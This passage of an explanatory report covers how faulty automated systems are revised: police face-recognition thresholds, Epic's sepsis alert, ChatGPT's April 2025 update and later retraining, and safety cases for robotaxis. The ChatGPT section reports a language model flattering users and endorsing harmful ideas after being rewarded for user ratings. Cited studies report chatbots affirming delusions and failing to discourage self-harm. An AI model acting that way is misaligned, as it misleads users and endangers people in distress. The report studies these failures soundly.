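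Meanwhile, police still use the old algorithm. The Home Office expected to start operational tests of the new one in early 2026, but now plans to make it available to forces in 2027 (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). Upgrading the existing software might have been quicker. Police use version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, although version 5.9 was available by December 2025. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions significantly reduced bias, but cited no independent test (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

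The government also plans a law requiring police forces to show independent evidence that their systems are not biased, and a new oversight body could pause the systems' use. That body would need to know the match threshold as well as the algorithm, because false matches will start to return if forces again complain of too few leads and someone lowers the new threshold below 3,052.

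## A hospital sepsis alert and its revision

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026) reports more than 350,000 deaths a year. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

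Epic Systems sells the electronic medical records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from the data in each patient's record. Each hospital chose a threshold, and the software alerted nurses or doctors when a score reached it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but in a large independent test it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

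### 843 found, 1,709 missed

For that test, Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
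|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it found, was 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have found fewer cases, about 463, so the scores had some predictive value.

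Staff already knew about most of the 843. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so it flagged 38 patients for each one the doctors might have missed.

The researchers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

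Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich quotes Epic's advice that a higher threshold would suit doctors and ward nurses in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients, and that customers could see its full formula, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*.

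The point about thresholds does not answer the main criticism, because the AUC covers every threshold and choosing a different one cannot improve it. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases. The 183 patients are a better argument, because a hospital might accept many wasted checks to save a few lives. But the alerts can save lives only if staff keep responding to them, and STAT reports that the model sent so many that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

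### What the model had learned

Epic had plenty of data, having developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, but billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

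Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that was not clinically meaningful. Later evidence fits this. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that one study, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model. The model could appear accurate when tested on labels like those in its training data.

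A second problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on such orders can seem accurate just by picking up on the doctors' suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this on 77,000 adults. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most.

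In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later review pooled the independent tests and found that the model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget.

More examples from a hospital's own wards could help with these local differences, but they would not have fixed the labels or the inputs. Antibiotic orders accompany sepsis in every hospital, so a model retrained on a million more records would learn the same shortcut.

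### New definition, new inputs, local records

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic made four main changes.

| Part of the system | Version 1 | Version 2 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis | Billing records, dated from the clinician's intervention | Sepsis-3, an international standard: suspected infection plus failing organs | Redesign |
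| Inputs | Include antibiotic orders | Rely less on antibiotic orders | Redesign |
| Type of model | A fixed weight for each input | A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones | Redesign |
| Training records | The same for every customer | Epic recommends adding the hospital's own | More data |

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, for example, Epic specified the type of model and its inputs. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

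The effects of the data and the redesign are hard to separate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of version 2 so far. All four health systems in the study trained the model on local records before using it, so the study cannot show how the redesigned model performs without local training. It also did not include version 1 retrained on local records.

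Some of its results do suggest that redesign mattered. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Local records alone could hardly have kept the drop that small. Mass General Brigham's results were less consistent. The AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues left out scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores from after the first lactate order. Part of this drop may have occurred because the analysis compared a different set of patients.

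### Better scores, many false alarms

The two studies together cover more than 425,000 encounters. To make the hospital systems comparable, the table reports results for each one at the threshold where the model finds 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters | AUC, version 2 | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 13% |
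| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 54,420 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |

In the first four systems, version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. A 2025 study in MetroHealth's emergency department had already found an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1.

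At Michigan, the 2021 figures work out at 22 cases found, 44 missed and 159 false alerts per 1,000 hospitalisations. Version 2 found 25, missed 16 and raised 163 false alerts per 1,000 encounters. The new version missed far fewer cases with about the same number of false alerts, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The comparison also makes version 2 look better than it should, because it excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model found there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. An alert could have come at most an hour earlier for these patients, so leaving them out matters less than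 the 30 per cent figure suggests.

The threshold needed to find 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff. As in face recognition, a lower threshold misses less but raises more false alarms. At a threshold of 9, Mass General Brigham would have found 82 per cent of cases but flagged about one in five of all its patients. The median warning time was 3.4 hours, which could be valuable because research cited by Dutta and colleagues links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

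Most of these figures count each patient once, using the highest score or the first alert. But nurses see a new score every 15 minutes, and the model performs much worse when every score is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per score, with the share of correct alerts falling from 14.5 to 4 per cent. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

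The results also depend on who counts as having sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 2,366 met a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. Even Sepsis-3 depends on what doctors suspect, because an infection counts only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the alert look correct. In the four-system study, the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, so this second effect was probably small.

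In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet in weeks in a software recall, but each of Epic's customers has to decide to change, prepare its records and train the model. A version with a known fault can therefore remain in use for years after the developer has replaced it.

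### Asking a clinician to confirm

Johns Hopkins University developed a different alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which prompts a clinician to review each warning and confirm or dismiss it. Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it in five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated. This check is more independent than a police lineup based on a face match, because a doctor can examine the patient and order tests.

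In a companion study, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital than the others, a relative reduction of about 19 per cent.

The study does not prove that the system saved these lives. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study did not directly compare hospitals with and without the system. It also did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly. Doctors may respond faster to textbook cases, which may also be easier to treat. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. The researchers could adjust for the severity recorded in the files but not for everything a doctor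 sees at the bedside. The bias could also go the other way if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients.

A stronger test would switch the alerts on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths among all sepsis patients in wards with and without them. Epic's model has no such evidence either. One before-and-after study found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced version 1, but Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which alone would lower the death rate. The four-system study of version 2 was not designed to measure deaths.

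### Approving updates in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for the advice and do not have to rely on the advice itself. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as an example of a device. The revised guidance, issued in January 2026, is more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation.

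The FDA still treats at least some sepsis alarms as devices. On 30 April 2026 it cleared one from Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026), a company founded by Suchi Saria, who led the Johns Hopkins research. The review took almost 14 months. Clearance means the FDA found the alarm substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and does not imply that the agency had proof the alarm reduces deaths. Clinicians may use it only alongside other evidence.

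Bayesian Health (2026) says that its product is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance and that such tools have historically been outside FDA oversight. If so, Epic's model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Hospitals now have a financial reason to prefer a cleared product, because Medicare approved an extra payment for Bayesian Health's device in September.

Clearance can make a model harder to improve, since a significant change normally needs a new submission. A company facing another 14-month review might put off retraining. Since 2022, US law has addressed this by letting the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the updates a company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The company can then release those updates without a new submission if it follows the plan.

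A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's records, as long as the AUC stays above 0.85 and at least one in five flagged patients has sepsis. Version 2 of Epic's model would meet those conditions at Emory but not at Michigan.

Such plans suit retraining on more data better than redesign, because a company can describe next year's retraining in advance but usually cannot describe the repair for a fault it has not yet found. Epic's change to a new definition of sepsis would probably have needed a new review. The tests in a plan also need accurate labels. If Epic had had a plan in 2018 that used billing records to decide who had sepsis, each retrained version could have passed while still missing the patients whose sepsis doctors had missed.

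## ChatGPT's flattering update and limits for young users

Epic's first sepsis model learned from records of what doctors had noticed rather than of who was ill. In April 2025 OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT. It began rewarding GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, for answers users had liked, and the updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Over the next ten months it retrained ChatGPT for conversations with people in distress, restricted what teenagers could do with it, and retired GPT-4o despite protests from users attached to it.

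### How users' ratings rewarded flattery

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its ChatGPT models first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

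The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

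Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and collecting ten times as many ratings would not change this.

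OpenAI's update combined more data with a redesign, because it made the ratings part of the training objective. Added data can cause a failure, but the amount of data was not the problem in this case.

### A test that users enjoyed

OpenAI tried the new model on standard sets of questions, ran safety tests and had experts chat with it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The standard test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. OpenAI had been discussing this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

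Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed these doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded. The testers' doubts were vague, but they did not depend on the ratings, so OpenAI should have given the doubts more weight.

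OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes ChatGPT uncritically praising virtually any idea, including harmful ones. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

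OpenAI acted much faster than Waymo did over school buses, because it was willing to return to the earlier model. But the rollback removed only what the update had added, and later tests found that the earlier GPT-4o still flattered users.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In its second, it promised to change how it decides on releases. These promises can be partly checked against OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a later notice (OpenAI, 2026).

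| Promise, April and May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a launch | Tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies arrived in October 2025, after GPT-5 had launched in August without them |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI installed a retrained model on 3 October 2025 and published its test results on 27 October, including a slightly higher rate of made-up answers |
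| Let users choose a personality | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offer different styles and controls for warmth |

Other promises are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early, but if a tester's doubts stopped a launch, the public might never hear of it.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. Later that month, users who had selected GPT-4o found ChatGPT switching models in the middle of a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a post quoted by Willison (2025), saying he had seen the "strong reactions". OpenAI had disclosed the plan, but many users evidently did not expect the change.

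Outside researchers also have trouble keeping up with changes to the models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-5 through the API, the connection that programmers use. In mid-August 2025 it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in such conversations. By early October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model name was the same. The October retraining could explain the reversal if their tests came after it.

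### Retraining with clinicians

For that retraining, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers and advised on guides to what a good answer should contain. The ideal answers added training data, and the guides changed the standard the company trained towards. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, so any improvement may not be due to the retraining alone.

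The figures below are the company's own, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor answers in real use, compared with August 2025 | Fall in poor answers to hard cases, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
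| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The percentages therefore amount to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

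The reductions are harder to interpret because, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, OpenAI reported relative changes instead of absolute ones. A 65 per cent reduction could mean that poor answers fell from 10 per cent of all answers to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. If poor answers were common before, many people in danger still receive them.

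The grading is also uncertain. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. OpenAI used a language model to grade its larger tests. On the mental health test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 per cent, but the company had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. Neither score measures performance in ordinary conversations.

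### Better than GPT-4o, but not steadily better

Independent tests mostly show that newer models handle these conversations better than GPT-4o. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, provides a baseline from late August 2025, five weeks before the retraining. Clinicians rated answers to 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral ones. In the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic messages, according to Psychiatric News. The paid version of GPT-5 gave less appropriate answers to psychotic messages at nine times the rate it did to neutral ones.

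Kirgis and colleagues also tested the ordinary ChatGPT interface, using another language model to play a user who drifted into conspiracy theories or delusions. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn, more often than it disagreed.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations supplied by 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed parts of these conversations and had other models write the next reply. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in about 50 per cent of the scored replies, compared with about 16 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4. These rates are much higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved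 badly.

Longer conversations made the models' behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30 per cent of the time, rising to 41 per cent with 350 earlier messages added. In October 2025, OpenAI had claimed that an earlier model was over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations, based on its own test. It has since added safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time.

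A newer model is not always safer. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12 per cent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but GPT-5.1 did so for 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 for 29 per cent. Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, did far better than all three. A commercial interest in Ash could bias that comparison, but it would not easily explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

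A model can avoid harmful answers and still give too little help to someone in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models from OpenAI and other companies on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians wrote or revised. The median model met 94.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 46 per cent of those for calming the situation. In about a third of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help.

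### Keeping teenagers out, or in a safer version

While OpenAI was retraining ChatGPT, it restricted what young people could use it for. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours and receive alerts if their child seems to be in serious distress. On 20 January 2026 it began using software to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get tighter limits on graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, according to TestingCatalog.

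Age prediction also lets OpenAI relax its rules for everyone else. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company introduced the feature while preparing to allow adult content.

ChatGPT soon placed some adults in the teenage version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. They can regain full access by sending a selfie or an official ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI. Many adults still object to having to hand over personal details to correct the software's mistake.

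OpenAI does not appear to have published the error rate. If 90 per cent of 800 million users are adults and the software misclassifies 2 per cent of them, 14.4 million adults will get the teenage version. The company can reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but then more teenagers will get the adult version.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went further in October 2025, announcing that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) links the decision to lawsuits alleging that the company's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

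Moore and colleagues report that 42 US states demanded protection against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". California passed a law in October 2025 that mostly requires redesign. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break.

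None of these companies or governments appears to have published evidence that the limits reduce self-harm, or figures on how many teenagers evade them. Age limits also do not help adults in distress.

The main objection to restriction is that it can take away support that people value. Chatbots can offer company and conversation at any hour, and a teenager who loses access may not turn to a parent or a counsellor instead. Some will probably move to another chatbot with weaker safeguards. Rein and colleagues cite research finding that poorly worded refusals discourage people from seeking help, so a well-meant block can do harm if it only ends the conversation. The objection is strongest against a complete ban like Character.AI's, because limits on sexual role play or dangerous challenges still let a teenager talk about a bad day.

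### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Others objected to losing the choice, which Lai found helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters wanted rather than what most users thought.

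On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That could still be about 800,000 people. The figure also understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only paying customers could select the model. Users planned street protests in San Francisco and other cities, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and more than 21,000 people signed a petition.

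OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although some members of the public were asking it to keep the model. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and programmers kept access through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. At the time, OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026).

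These demands might be compatible if a model can be warm without being dangerous. Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with three OpenAI models and had a language model score the replies. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini had similar empathy scores, 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the researchers thought chatbots should leave to professionals.

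The protesters may still be right that something was lost. Both empathy scores were so close to the maximum that the test had little room to show a difference, and users may have missed a tone or familiar style that the scale did not measure.

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both versions gave more harmful answers than GPT-5 in *Beyond Simulations*. The feedback may not be the cause, since OpenAI also changed other things in those versions. But the April 2025 update had already shown that a model can become more popular with its users while becoming less safe for them.

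## Safety cases as a condition for resuming service

California has not said how much evidence it wants before Waymo's cars return to the state's freeways. Waymo's own judgement proved unreliable in 2026, when the company resumed freeway driving after a software update and its cars later entered closed lanes again. A list of finished repairs is a weak reason to lift a restriction because it shows what engineers changed but not whether the changes worked.

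A safety case states a claim about safety, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. The AI developer Anthropic has sketched safety cases for its own models and says the argument should be clear and checkable. It estimates that a complete safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### A small case for returning to the freeway

Suppose a robotaxi company wants a regulator to lift a freeway ban. It claims that its cars will enter fewer than 1 in 400 of the closed lanes they come across, then divides this main claim into smaller ones that engineers can test.

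| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cars recognise a closure from at least 500 feet away | Recordings of many different closures, by day and by night | Late recognition, even if the car still stops |
| A car that recognises a closure stays out of it | Track tests and simulation | A car that detects the cones and drives on |
| A car that enters by mistake slows down and alerts staff | Drills on a closed road | A car that enters without staff noticing |
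| The tested closures resemble those on the road | Road agencies' records | A type of closure that the tests left out |

The 500 feet comes from the car's speed, since a car that brakes gently from 65 mph needs about 450 feet to stop.

The company has to show how these claims support the main one. For instance, it must explain why success at planned roadworks is evidence that the cars can handle a police traffic break. Waymo's June remedy may not have carried over from roadworks to traffic breaks. If a company has to write down its assumption that a remedy will carry over, a reviewer can challenge it before the cars return to service.

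Companies often prefer a broader claim, that their cars cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider this necessary but insufficient. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. The comparison with human drivers is also easy to get wrong, because risk depends on the type of road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A safety case for freeways therefore needs to compare the cars with human drivers on freeways, and to make a separate claim about road workers.

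### How UL 4600 exposes a false assumption

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its main author. It requires the company to write a safety case, have independent assessors check it, and keep testing its claims once the vehicles are in service. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

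For this last step, the company uses safety performance indicators, each of which pairs a particular claim with a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as written, and the company has to find out why and correct the vehicle, the argument or both.

Suppose the company's maps omit 1 in 20 closures, and its cars, without the maps, fail to recognise 1 in 50. In its safety case, the company multiplies the two rates and concludes that both protections will fail together at 1 in 1,000 closures. The cars then enter 3 of the first 300. If the calculation were right, the chance of three or more entries would be only about 0.4 per cent.

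Engineers check the maps and the recognition software, and both perform exactly as claimed. But the company wrongly assumed that they fail independently. Emergency closures are missing from the maps and also look unusual, so the cars miss 1 in 5 of the unmapped closures instead of 1 in 50. Both systems therefore fail on 1 in 100 closures, ten times the rate the company claimed. Improving the software's average recognition score might not fix this, because the company needs better recognition of emergency closures in particular.

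Incidents can disprove a claim in the same way, even if nobody is hurt. For example, an indicator that counted entries into closed lanes would have shown within three days that Waymo's restriction of 6 November was not working.

A company can only set indicator thresholds for things it has thought of measuring, so it also needs a way to take in reports from police, road crews and passengers. Austin's school district, for example, found most of the school bus violations by reviewing its own video.

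### What Waymo's auditors examined

Waymo published an overview of its approach to safety cases in 2023. The company sets out its claims in tables, in ordinary language, and uses the same structure for each of its safety methods. The overview uses its collision avoidance tests as an example. Waymo says it designed the approach to limit confirmation bias, and it discusses who should write and review the case. The overview does not contain the full case.

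Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025, the month it opened freeway rides to the public, that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety case, including its policy documents, management and working practices, according to the trade site EVMagz. They also spent several days inspecting the remote assistance operation and compared it with an industry group's guidelines. A year earlier, TÜV SÜD had reviewed the company's work with emergency services, Waymo (2024) reported.

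Both audits examined procedures. The published descriptions mention no road tests, no approval of a particular software version and no error rate for remote staff. The remote assistant's mistake about a school bus in Austin and the freeway incursions both came after the audits. The auditors may still have been right, since a company can follow good procedures and have faulty software. But a regulator would learn little from either audit about how the cars respond to cones.

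### 1,200 closures without a mistake

Suppose the company estimates that its cars used to enter 1 in 200 of the closures they encountered, and the regulator wants evidence that a fix has at least halved that rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 1 in 400, the cars must encounter about 1,200 closures without entering one, according to the rule of three.

| True rate after the fix | Chance of passing 1,200 closures without a failure |
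|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (no improvement) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 400 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 94% |

A fix that did nothing is very likely to fail the test. But many good fixes also fail, including 70 per cent of those that make the cars five times safer. The regulator could allow one failure and lengthen the test to about 1,900 closures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 4,000 closures, this would raise the chance of passing from 74 to 92 per cent.

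The company has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts the short test and switches to the long one after a failure, cars with a true rate of 1 in 400 get two chances to pass, and their probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

The closures also have to be independent, so ten cars passing the same row of cones do not count as ten passes. The correlation between the cars' results is 0 if the passes are unrelated and 1 if all ten cars always do the same thing. At a correlation of 0.5, ten passes count as about 1.8 independent ones, so the company needs 6,600 passes instead of 1,200. Cars with identical software could easily have a higher correlation.

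Software updates can also interrupt the test, just as they can interrupt a fleet's mileage record. A company whose cars encounter 300 different closures a month needs four months to complete the test. If it updates its software every month, it has to argue that the changes do not affect how the cars respond to cones.

### Why simulation can't supply all 1,200

A company could simulate 1,200 closures in far less time than its cars would take to encounter them, without endangering anyone. It could also vary the light, the speed and the spacing of the cones, and repeat the most dangerous situations as often as it liked. But the resulting failure rate would cover only the closures its engineers thought of, in the proportions they chose.

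Rerunning old incidents in simulation, as Uber did with the Tempe crash, is a limited test because engineers wrote the fix with those incidents in mind. A recording of an incident also becomes unreliable once the new software acts differently from the old. For example, if the original car drove between traffic cones and the new one brakes, the simulator has to estimate how a lorry behind it would have reacted.

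Developers can test the simulator by first running the old, faulty software in it. If the software enters the lanes that the real cars entered, the simulator has captured at least some of what went wrong. If the software handles them all correctly, a perfect score for the new version is weak evidence that the fix works. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults and rejecting bad fixes than at proving that a fix works.

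### Cases written to fit a decision

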